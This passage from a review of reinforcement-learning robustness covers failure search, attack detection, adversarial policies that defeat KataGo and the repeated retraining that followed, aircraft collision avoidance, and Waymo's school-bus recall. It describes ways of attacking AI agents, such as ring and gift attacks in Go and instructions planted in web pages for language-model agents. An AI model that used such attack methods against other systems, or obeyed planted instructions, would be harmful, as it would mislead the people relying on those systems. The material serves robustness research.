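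| Test | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |

The guided search was about 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car, including the time needed to train the predictor. It needed no new failures to get started, because the earlier versions of the agent had already failed during training.

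The method works if weaker and stronger versions of the agent have trouble with the same starting conditions. The search only needs the predictor to rank starting poses correctly by how likely the agent is to fall, so the predictor can badly overestimate how often the finished agent falls. But if early versions fall when they start on one leg, while the finished agent falls only with an arm raised, the predictor directs the search to the wrong poses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the work.

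The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a new fall this way, but for one of the five humanoids, none of the old poses caused a fall. For the racing car, replaying found no failures, because fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the test. An agent can learn to handle the cases in which it failed but keep the weakness that caused those failures. An operator who retrains a system on its recorded accidents and then tests it by replaying them may therefore conclude too soon that the problem has gone.

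The predictor also helped measure how often an agent fails. Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions according to the square root of their predicted risk, so that a pose with 100 times the risk came up ten times as often, and corrected the result with importance weights. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000. The failure rate is estimated from the episodes, so the designer does not have to supply it, but the estimate holds only for the distribution of poses or tracks that the designer chose.

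They used this measure to compare 50 versions of one humanoid saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The guided estimate picked a version more than three times as reliable. Later versions were not always more reliable than earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to falls being rare in training, which gave the learning rule few failures to learn from.

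They suggest retraining the agents on the failures they found, but did not do so. The closest they came was training the racing car on tracks with sharper turns than it would later meet. This made failures more common in training and reduced the car's failure rate on its normal tracks about twentyfold. The search stayed within the normal range of tracks and poses, with no attacker and no broken parts, so the results do not show how these agents would cope with attacks or malfunctions.

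### Detecting an attack from unexpected losses

*Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) lets an agent learn while attacks on its sensors start and stop. An agent with a single policy has to learn from a mixture of true and false readings, which can leave it with a policy that suits neither. The paper's agent has one policy for normal operation and another for attacks, and a third learner, the master, chooses between them.

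The master's only information about the attack is whether recent results were better or worse than each policy predicted. In the simplest case, this signal is the temporal-difference error. A run of negative errors suggests that the readings have become unreliable, and the master learns which policy gets more reward in that situation.

Havens and colleagues first tested the two policies on balancing a pole, with a master that was told when attacks were under way. In one test, attacks took up half of all steps and lasted 200 steps on average. When tested without attacks, an ordinary learner earned 47% of the normal reward, while the agent with two policies earned 99%. During training, with the attacks included, they earned 24% and 55%. When attacks instead switched on and off at random from step to step, they earned almost the same during training, 75% and 76%. Keeping two policies therefore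 helps most when attacks are long, which is the case that Q(κ) leaves out.

The master that had to detect attacks for itself faced repeated cycles of 5,000 steps under attack followed by 10,000 without. Starting from two untrained policies, it learned to use one during most of the attacked steps and the other when there was no attack. The evidence for this is a plot of its choices; the 99% figure applies to the version that was told about the attacks. Havens and colleagues also report that the learning process is hard to keep stable.

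A third of the agent's steps were under attack, far more exposure than any real system should need. The attacks changed the readings by random amounts, in some tests from a range not centred on zero, and were not designed to exploit the agent's policy. Because the agent learned without an attack model, it also had to experience each attack before it could respond. Havens and colleagues accept that detection comes late and may require long periods of attack before it works at all. An agent beside a cliff may fall before it detects the first attack.

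The method also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the reward, because the master uses the reward to detect trouble. It could offer little against a takeover, because switching policies does not affect the steps that the intruder controls. At most, it could help the agent recover between those steps.

### Preparing several policies and choosing among them in use

An agent can respond faster if it does not have to learn a new policy during the attack. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that designed ARRLC, take this approach in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*. Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies against a simulated attacker, then chooses among them after deployment according to the rewards they earn.

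The policies should have different strengths. Suppose policy A earns 100 points without attacks and 20 under attack, while policy B earns 70 and 60. A third policy that earns 80 and 35 adds nothing, because choosing between A and B by coin toss gives 85 and 40 on average. To find each new policy, PROTECTED searches for an attack under which that policy would do much better than every policy already in the set.

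Once deployed, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and raises the probability of drawing policies that succeed. Because an episode gives no information about the policies not drawn, the agent divides each reward by the probability of having drawn the policy that earned it. A reward of 3,000 from a policy with a one in five chance of being drawn counts as 15,000, which makes up for the four episodes in five when that policy is not drawn. This is importance sampling again, but here the probabilities are known exactly because the agent sets them, and the method does not require knowing how often attacks occur.

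For K policies, T episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Liu and colleagues cite a guarantee that the agent's average loss per episode, compared with always using the best policy in the set, is at most

2H √(K log K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 20% of the highest possible reward. Getting this down to 1% would take about 320,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agent did much better than the guarantee and identified its best policy within 800 episodes.

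The guarantee doesn't help against attacks that every policy in the set handles poorly. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need a very large set. Their example has two states, each with its own correct action, and the attacker can swap the two readings at any step, which gives 2ᴴ possible patterns of swapping over H steps. For any set with fewer than 2ᴴ policies, the attacker has a strategy against which every policy in the set scores at least a quarter of a point less than the best response. For 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million, but a quarter of a point out of 20 is a small loss, so a much smaller set could still be useful.

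They tested a set of five policies on the four MuJoCo robots used for ATLA and WocaR, with the same limits on false readings. Each cell gives WocaR's score, then PROTECTED's.

| Robot | No attack | ATLA's attacker | PA-ATLA's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 3,652 | 2,390 / 2,526 | 2,579 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 6,319 | 3,770 / 6,085 | 2,722 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 7,095 | 5,365 / 5,089 | 4,269 / 4,411 |
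| Ant | 5,596 / 5,769 | 3,822 / 4,524 | 3,164 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED scores higher in all but one comparison, with by far the largest gains on Walker2d. On Hopper, its lead under attack is smaller than the spread between episodes. Each score is an average over 50 episodes, so it probably describes the agent after it has found its best policy and leaves out the reward lost while choosing it.

Another test helps separate the benefit of preparing policies in advance from the benefit of choosing among them. Liu and colleagues let the agent choose in the same way among the three older policies, from ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR. Under PA-ATLA's attacker, this set scored 3,246 on the Ant, compared with 3,164 for WocaR alone and 4,312 for PROTECTED. On Walker2d, the scores were 3,158, 2,722 and 5,803, in the same order. Most of the gain therefore came from PROTECTED's prepared policies. However, the older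 policies were all trained for the worst case, so they may have been too alike for choosing among them to help much.

The benefit of learning during use was clearer when the attacks changed. On the Ant, Liu and colleagues switched PA-ATLA's attacker on and off, either at regular intervals or at random, and PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than the fixed policies tested against it. It shifted towards different policies as the attacks started and stopped. Liu and colleagues also tested random false readings larger than the assumed limit. PROTECTED's scores fell more slowly than those of PA-ATLA and WocaR as the errors grew, except on the Hopper, where all three were nearly equal under the largest errors.

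These attacks differ from the training attacks in strategy, timing or size, but they all falsify readings. If a leg motor failed, the agent would try its five policies and settle on the least bad one, which might still be useless. The agent also has to survive the trials, which can take up to 800 episodes. That is a modest number for a simulated robot, but on a power grid with three-day episodes, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues, 800 episodes would last more than six years.

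## Contests between trained agents and attackers who adapt

Researchers who test their own defence usually decide what the attacker may do. A stricter test is to finish the defence first and then let someone look for a way round it. The attacker can practise on the finished agent, drop what fails and develop what works, which is likely to expose a false assumption in the defence. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by training new attackers against their finished robots, but those attackers could only shift readings within the limits the robots had trained for.

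In the contests below, the attacker is another player or a bystander in the same environment, and doesn't take over the agent's actions or falsify its readings. The longest series of these contests was played in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

### An attack on the strongest public Go program

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it in this way. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

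Self-play trains an agent against an artificial attacker that is a copy of itself. It relies on the assumption that an agent able to play well against itself can also handle opponents who play differently. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by freezing a 2022 version of KataGo and training another network only to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the network's weights, and it had to play legal moves. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

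The first attack exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. The attacker took 20 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to train, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

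Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a very different attack. The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 96% against the version with the passing rule. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The attacker's training took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives 10%, because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

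The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

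Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A single opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never expose a mistake both sides share. The result resembles support shift. Legal moves can reach all of these positions, but two copies of KataGo had little incentive to play towards them.

### Training on known losing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He later added positions found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits.

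Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, responded by training the attacker further. The table gives the attackers' win rates against successive versions of KataGo. The second column is for an attack whose positions KataGo had already trained on, and the others are for the attack newly trained against the version being tested or a close predecessor.

| KataGo version | Attack known in training | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, more search |
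|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% | 18% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

Tseng and colleagues found a second attack on the December 2023 version. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and fewer when it searched further. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so the mistake did not come from a missing input.

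In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the latest ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. This repair took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. The last row shows its results.

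To a human player, all these rings are the same problem with the same solution, which is to capture the small group inside before the opponent can capture the ring. KataGo's network doesn't seem to have learned this general solution. The ring, the group inside it and the stones around it can vary in size and position in so many combinations that adding examples of each variation as it turns up could take a very long time.

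### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Defenders can also look for the variations themselves. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. When training KataGo, they had it play 18% of its games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

KataGo did not forget how to handle earlier attacks, which is a risk of alternating training. Given at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, it won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker but seldom won them all, even though these attackers play very poor Go.

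Tseng and colleagues then tested the final version, first by continuing the series and training the ninth attacker against it. They also trained two separate attackers against it without using the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to.

| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | not listed | 59% | 42% |
| First separate attacker | 81% | 4% | not listed |
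| Second separate attacker | 91% | 5% | not listed |

All three use rings. The defence held up well against the two separate attackers once KataGo searched further, and the attackers' progress had levelled off by the time training stopped. They may not have reached their limit, because the original ring attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The ninth attacker's results prove that such methods exist against the final version too.

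The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 version won 66% of games against the final version. A perfect Go player would also be robust, so this loss comes from the training method, not from Go itself. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength when they chose to devote more games to attacks than KataGo's developer had.

### A different kind of network

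KataGo's developer had suggested another explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule might fail on a ring that spans much of the board.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes this weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original ring attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause. Self-play may still be a cause, because the new program also learned that way.

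Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a better result for a network that mixes the two designs. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the attacker in these games had trained against KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer looked even safer before its attacker adapted.

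KataGo itself first supported transformers in an official release in July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined its main training run on 25 August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Greater strength alone did not remove the weakness in the past, and switching to transformers did not remove it from Tseng and colleagues' program.

### A bystander across the road

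An attacker can also work through something that has no bearing on the agent's task, unlike an opponent's moves in Go. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walked about on the other side of a road that neither he nor the robot could cross. He couldn't touch the robot, the boxes or the cart, but the robot's network also received his position.

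A robot could earn at most 6 points, less a small penalty for each step. Lim and Soh trained five robots while the human moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then trained three attackers against each robot. The attackers controlled only the human's movements and gained whatever the robot lost. Average scores fell by up to 126%, so some robots ended below zero. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner and the robot stopped moving until time ran out.

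The robot's readings were accurate and complete, so better sensors would not have helped. Lim and Soh had expected the network to learn to ignore the human's position, but its weights on that input did not shrink to zero. In training, the human had made small random movements and rarely visited the edges of his area. When an attacker stood there, the network received a combination of inputs it had hardly ever seen. Some attackers also worked against robots they had not trained with. One robot lost about 6 points to such an attacker.

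Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered much more of his area. The new robots averaged at least 5.27 points against each of the 15 attackers. The network still responded to the human's position, but it had now been trained with him in most of the places where he could stand. Lim and Soh only had to vary an input that had seemed irrelevant, without assuming anything about the attacker's aims. They do not state whether they retrained the attackers against the new robots, the step that defeated the defences in Go. Covering all the possible positions would also be much harder with a crowd than with one person on a small strip of ground.

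Language models that browse the web and use tools are exposed in a similar way. They read pages, messages and files written by strangers, and an attacker can place instructions in any of them. The attacker doesn't have to falsify the model's input, because the instructions are actually in the text it reads. The designer can't simply remove that text, because the model needs to read it to do its work.

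According to Tseng and colleagues, large language models are among the systems that fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, and Go is one of the easier cases to defend. A Go attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, while the author of a web page can write anything. KataGo is also far more skilled than the people who beat it. But Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can limit queries and change the model without notice. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker may still be able to develop a method on a public system and transfer it to a private one.

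### A proof that repeated training can work

Alternating attack and defence failed in Go, but *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that a version of it converges to the most robust policy available. In the paper's model, an attacker partly controls another agent in the environment. At each step, that agent follows the attacker's policy with probability κ and its normal policy otherwise.

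Writing π for the agent's policy, b for the other agent's normal policy and a for the attacker's, the agent looks for the π that maximises

min V(π, (1 − κ)b + κa)

where V is the agent's expected return and the minimum covers every policy a that the attacker could choose. With κ = 1 the attacker has full control, as in Go. This problem is harder than that of Tessler and colleagues, where only one controller acts at a time. Here both agents act at the same step, so the agent's best action depends on the attacker's.

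Ordinary alternating training may cycle on this problem without settling. Liu and colleagues prevent that by having the two sides learn at very different speeds. The attacker first finds the best attack on the agent's current policy. The agent then takes one small step to improve its result against that attack, and the attacker starts again. The agent never adapts too closely to one attacker, because the attacker changes as soon as another method works better.

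The number of steps needed to come within δ of the most robust policy is on the order of 1/δ², multiplied by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and a measure of how hard the environment is to explore. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies the agent passes through, and the method returns one of them at random. In a version that needs less computation, both sides take small steps, but the agent's are smaller than the attacker's by a factor on the order of δ⁴. For δ = 0.1, they are about 10,000 times smaller.

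The proof holds only if the environment has finitely many states and actions and the designer knows κ and the other agent's normal policy. It covers attackers who choose any policy for the agent they take over, but not attackers who alter the victim's readings or the environment's rules. It also requires each policy to be stored as a table with an entry for every action in every state, which is impossible for Go with its roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

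The measure of exploration is the ratio of how often the agents visit a state to how often an episode starts there. If a state accounts for half of all visits and one episode in 1,000 starts there, the ratio is 500. An ordinary game of Go always starts from an empty board, so the ratio is infinite for every other position and the theorem gives no limit on training time. Starting games from known losing positions, as KataGo's developer did, makes the ratio finite for those positions, but someone must discover them first.

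Tseng and colleagues' procedure was also almost the opposite of the theorem's first method, which would have required the strongest attack after every small change to KataGo's network. They trained KataGo against a fixed attacker until its win rate stopped rising, and only then let the attacker respond. Several of their attackers stopped improving against KataGo at 64 visits or fewer, so KataGo sometimes trained against an attack far from the strongest.

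Liu and colleagues tested their method on a three-card version of poker and on simulated sumo wrestling. In the wrestling task, they trained new attackers to adapt to each finished agent. The agent trained at two speeds, with its attacker learning faster, lost less often than agents trained at one speed or by two forms of self-play. The advantage also held when the attacker's degree of control differed from the one assumed in training. These results support this approach, though the proof does not cover the wrestling agents, which use neural networks.

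### What each repair costs the attacker

KataGo's history gives a rough measure of whether repairs increase the compute an attack needs. The original ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train from nothing, and adapting it to the May 2023 version took another 1,155. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later versions, starting from that adapted attacker each time. They used 1,098 GPU-days on the December 2023 version and only 293 on the May 2024 version, less than 1% of the compute that KataGo's own training had used by then.

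Tseng and colleagues attribute the slower run to its long training schedule and to an unlucky choice of ring, which was hard to improve, so the fall from 1,098 to 293 doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to attack. But the figures also give no sign that attacks were getting steadily harder, and an attacker who has broken one version has most of what he needs to break the next.

The repairs did make attacks less reliable against deep search. The original attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 56% at 65,536 visits, although Tseng and colleagues stopped its training while it was still improving.

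In the nine-round experiment, the compute needed to train an attacker seemed to rise. The first attacker took 238 GPU-days and advanced to playing KataGo at 1,024 visits. The ninth took 1,005 GPU-days and reached 512 visits. The attackers in between took from 273 to 1,195 GPU-days with no clear trend, partly because Tseng and colleagues changed the training schedule and stopped some attackers early.

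The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the nine attackers. A defender who already has examples of an attack can therefore repair the agent with relatively little compute, and the repair stops everyone who copies the attack without adapting it. Preparing for the next attack also requires searching for it, which in this experiment took 18 times as much compute as the repairs.

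An operator can leave that search to real attackers, as KataGo's developer partly did when he used positions found by online players. The operator then doesn't have to find each attack, but the agent loses to it first. In Go a loss does no harm, and the developer can replay the position as often as he likes. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with less computation, training against a varied population of opponents, and using defences that keep updating while an attacker is still learning. Their own attackers all trained against a frozen target, which continual updates would take away. Regular updates alone may not be enough, however. The attacker that took 1,098 GPU-days trained for months against new versions of KataGo as they came out, and it kept beating later ones until the developer added its positions to the training.

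## Records of deployed systems: aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars

Designers of aircraft and cars also learn from failures, but a failure in service can kill people, and nobody can replay it the way KataGo's developer replayed lost positions. Two sets of records are detailed enough to follow. Aircraft collision-avoidance devices give advice based on assumptions about pilots, and a collision in 2002 proved one of those assumptions false. The robotaxi company Waymo has repaired its cars' software several times after road incidents, and similar incidents have followed some of the repairs. None of these events involved an attacker, so the records are evidence only about malfunctions and unforeseen situations.

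### Advice that a pilot may ignore

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend, but it does not steer the aircraft. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reports that engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over many years, and that nobody can now reconstruct the reasons for some of them.

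When TCAS compares manoeuvres, its rules assume that every pilot waits five seconds after an instruction and then accelerates at 0.25 g, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). Radar recordings show that pilots' actual responses vary.

ACAS X, the intended successor, deals with this variation directly. Its designers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million states. Each state gives the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the actions are the instructions the system can give, including no instruction. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small penalty to each alert.

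The designers then use dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of the potential collision and works backwards. Suppose that in some state just before that moment, the chance of a near collision is 20% with an instruction to climb and 30% with no instruction. If the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for giving an instruction, the average penalty is 0.21 with the instruction to climb and 0.30 without it. The table therefore records "climb" and 0.21 for that state, and the calculation for the step before uses 0.21 as the penalty for arriving there. A desktop computer fills in the table in about ten minutes. In flight, the device only has to estimate the current state once a second and look up the answer.

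The 2012 method is planning from a model, with no trial and error. The designers supply the probabilities, and the computer finds the best instructions without flying any encounters. The table does not change in flight, so to improve it the designers compute a new one and upload it. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, nevertheless describes the system as using machine learning.

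*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, models how pilots respond to a collision avoidance system. Each second after the first instruction, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to follow it. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about 16% of pilots take at least ten seconds and about 3% take at least twenty. If the system changes its instruction, the chance rises to 1/4 and the average delay falls to three seconds. In one version of the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to the change follows neither instruction, and in the other, the pilot continues to follow the old one.

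The pilot model is a prior over controllers. The pilot's own flying determines what the aircraft does until the pilot responds to the device, whose instruction determines it afterwards. Unlike in Q(κ), control persists, so a pilot who has begun to climb keeps climbing for as long as the instruction stands. In the earlier model with separate rates for gaining and losing control, the pilot's own flying corresponds to the intruder, with μ = 1/6 and λ = 0. The device cannot directly observe whether the pilot is following its instruction, so it infers this from the aircraft's vertical speed.

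The prior over pilot response times changes the advice considerably. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so the best policy gives no alert in the last five seconds, when nobody could act on it. If response times vary, late alerts become worthwhile because some pilots may respond at once, and earlier alerts become worthwhile because others may be slow. Suppose a climb takes ten seconds to open a safe gap. If every pilot responds in exactly five seconds, an alert 15 seconds ahead always works. If pilots instead have a 1/6 chance of responding each second, that alert works about 67% of the time, and an alert 25 seconds ahead works about 95% of the time. The earlier alert is safer but will more often prove unnecessary.

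### Tests with the wrong pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed one set of instructions for punctual pilots and one for each version of the variable pilot. They compared all three with TCAS on half a million simulated encounters, drawn from a statistical model built from nine months of radar recordings. They counted a near collision whenever the other aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table gives near collisions per million encounters.

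| Pilots in the test | Planned for punctual pilots | Planned for variable pilots, first version | Planned for variable pilots, second version | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | 58 | 59 | 73 | 113 |
| Variable, first version | 140 | 72 | 79 | 269 |
| Variable, second version | 93 | 65 | 67 | 206 |

The logic that assumed punctual pilots had 142% more near collisions when the pilots followed the first variable model. The opposite mistake, assuming variable pilots when they were punctual, made no measurable difference to safety, since the difference between 59 and 58 is well within the margin of error. It did raise the share of encounters with alerts from 11.5% to 12.9%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS. As in the example of the risky and safe states, preparing for too much trouble did far less harm than preparing for too little.

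Nineteen seconds into one of the simulated encounters, the new logic told the pilot to descend because it put the expected cost of that instruction at 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no instruction and 0.055 for an instruction to climb. The aircraft passed with 441 feet between them vertically. When TCAS was used instead, it gave the same instruction six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision.

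These tests cover only a limited range of wrong assumptions. The same designers wrote all three pilot models, which differ in how quickly the pilot responds and what he does after the instruction changes. None includes a pilot who deliberately does the opposite of the first instruction because someone else has told him to. The other aircraft carries no collision avoidance device, and its vertical speed varies at random.

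In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a more developed version of ACAS X with TCAS. They used the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the device divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, so TCAS prevented about 91% of near collisions and ACAS X about 95%. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts. (The article states the gain in safety as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The two ratios imply a reduction of about 46%.)

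ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, giving over a third more alerts. The designers had left such approaches out of the model because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake, so the logic treated ordinary landings as possible collisions.

Near collisions are too rare in radar recordings to give a reliable estimate of the risk, so these results depend on simulation. The engineers generated many artificial encounters and, for some procedures, added blunders by pilots and errors by air traffic controllers. They also altered flight paths recorded before TCAS to create unlikely encounters that were hard to resolve. MGHPCC reports that ACAS X now has versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small unmanned aircraft, and that testing has since grown to billions of simulated flight hours. These simulations still include only the kinds of mistake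 that people built into them.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the FAA, the US aviation authority, lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

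Both aircraft carried TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their devices exchange messages so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The Tupolev's device instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. On the cockpit recording, the crew remark that the device says "climb" and that the controller is guiding them down. They continued to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, their device instructed them to climb faster. The Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own device had instructed, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

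In the terms of the earlier sections, the air traffic controller was a controller missing from the designers' list, though he was not malicious. The crew obeyed him promptly, and the rules of TCAS had no adequate response to a pilot who persistently flew against its instructions. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that the collision would not have happened if the Boeing's device had recognised this and reversed its own instruction from "descend" to "climb", but its logic did not allow that reversal.

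Engineers then revised the rule. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer cite a safety analysis of a proposed change to the reversal logic, which the US standards body RTCA published in November 2005. They write that when an aircraft moves against its instruction, version 7.1 of TCAS reverses the instruction under certain conditions, so that two aircraft do not chase each other up or down.

A single accident was enough to identify the missing rule because investigators could reconstruct it second by second and engineers could work out its cause. A temporal-difference learner does not work out causes, and in the cliff example its estimate was still well short of the true value after ten falls. The engineers' repair came more than three years after the accident, which killed 71 people. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the repair as a modification for this specific situation only, and argue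 that making TCAS robust in general requires a new design.

The investigators also tried to change how people behave. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they found the international rules on responding to collision-avoidance devices ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently as a result. They also criticised the Swiss air traffic service for its training and safety management. According to FlightGlobal, their 21 recommendations include requiring pilots to follow the device whatever a controller says, and automatically sending the device's instructions to the controller.

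The revised reversal rule protects an aircraft when pilots don't behave as assumed, and the first recommendation makes pilots more likely to behave that way. Designers can do both when a system depends on trained people, but they have no comparable way to make an attacker behave as they assume.

### A repair for school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless robotaxis in several American cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), although the repair is usually a software update. These reports describe the faults and how engineers studied incidents and rewrote the software in response. They don't describe how Waymo trained its driving policy, so they don't show how much the policy depends on reinforcement learning or on simulated rare events.

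NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The dangerous behaviour came from combining two features that were each reasonable. Waymo had built its cars to make way for priority vehicles, including school buses, and this caused no such problem until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

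The report dates the first known event to 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company installed new software between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 cars. By then it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. None of the events led to a collision.

The incidents continued after the repair. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more in November, after Waymo had said its updates resolved the issue. The district's 20th citation of the school year came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had told it the fault was fixed, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The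 district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the count was 23 by late January.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for an Austin bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The November repair had changed how the car weighed waiting for a bus against blocking it, so it could not correct for a false answer from a person whose job was to resolve such doubts.

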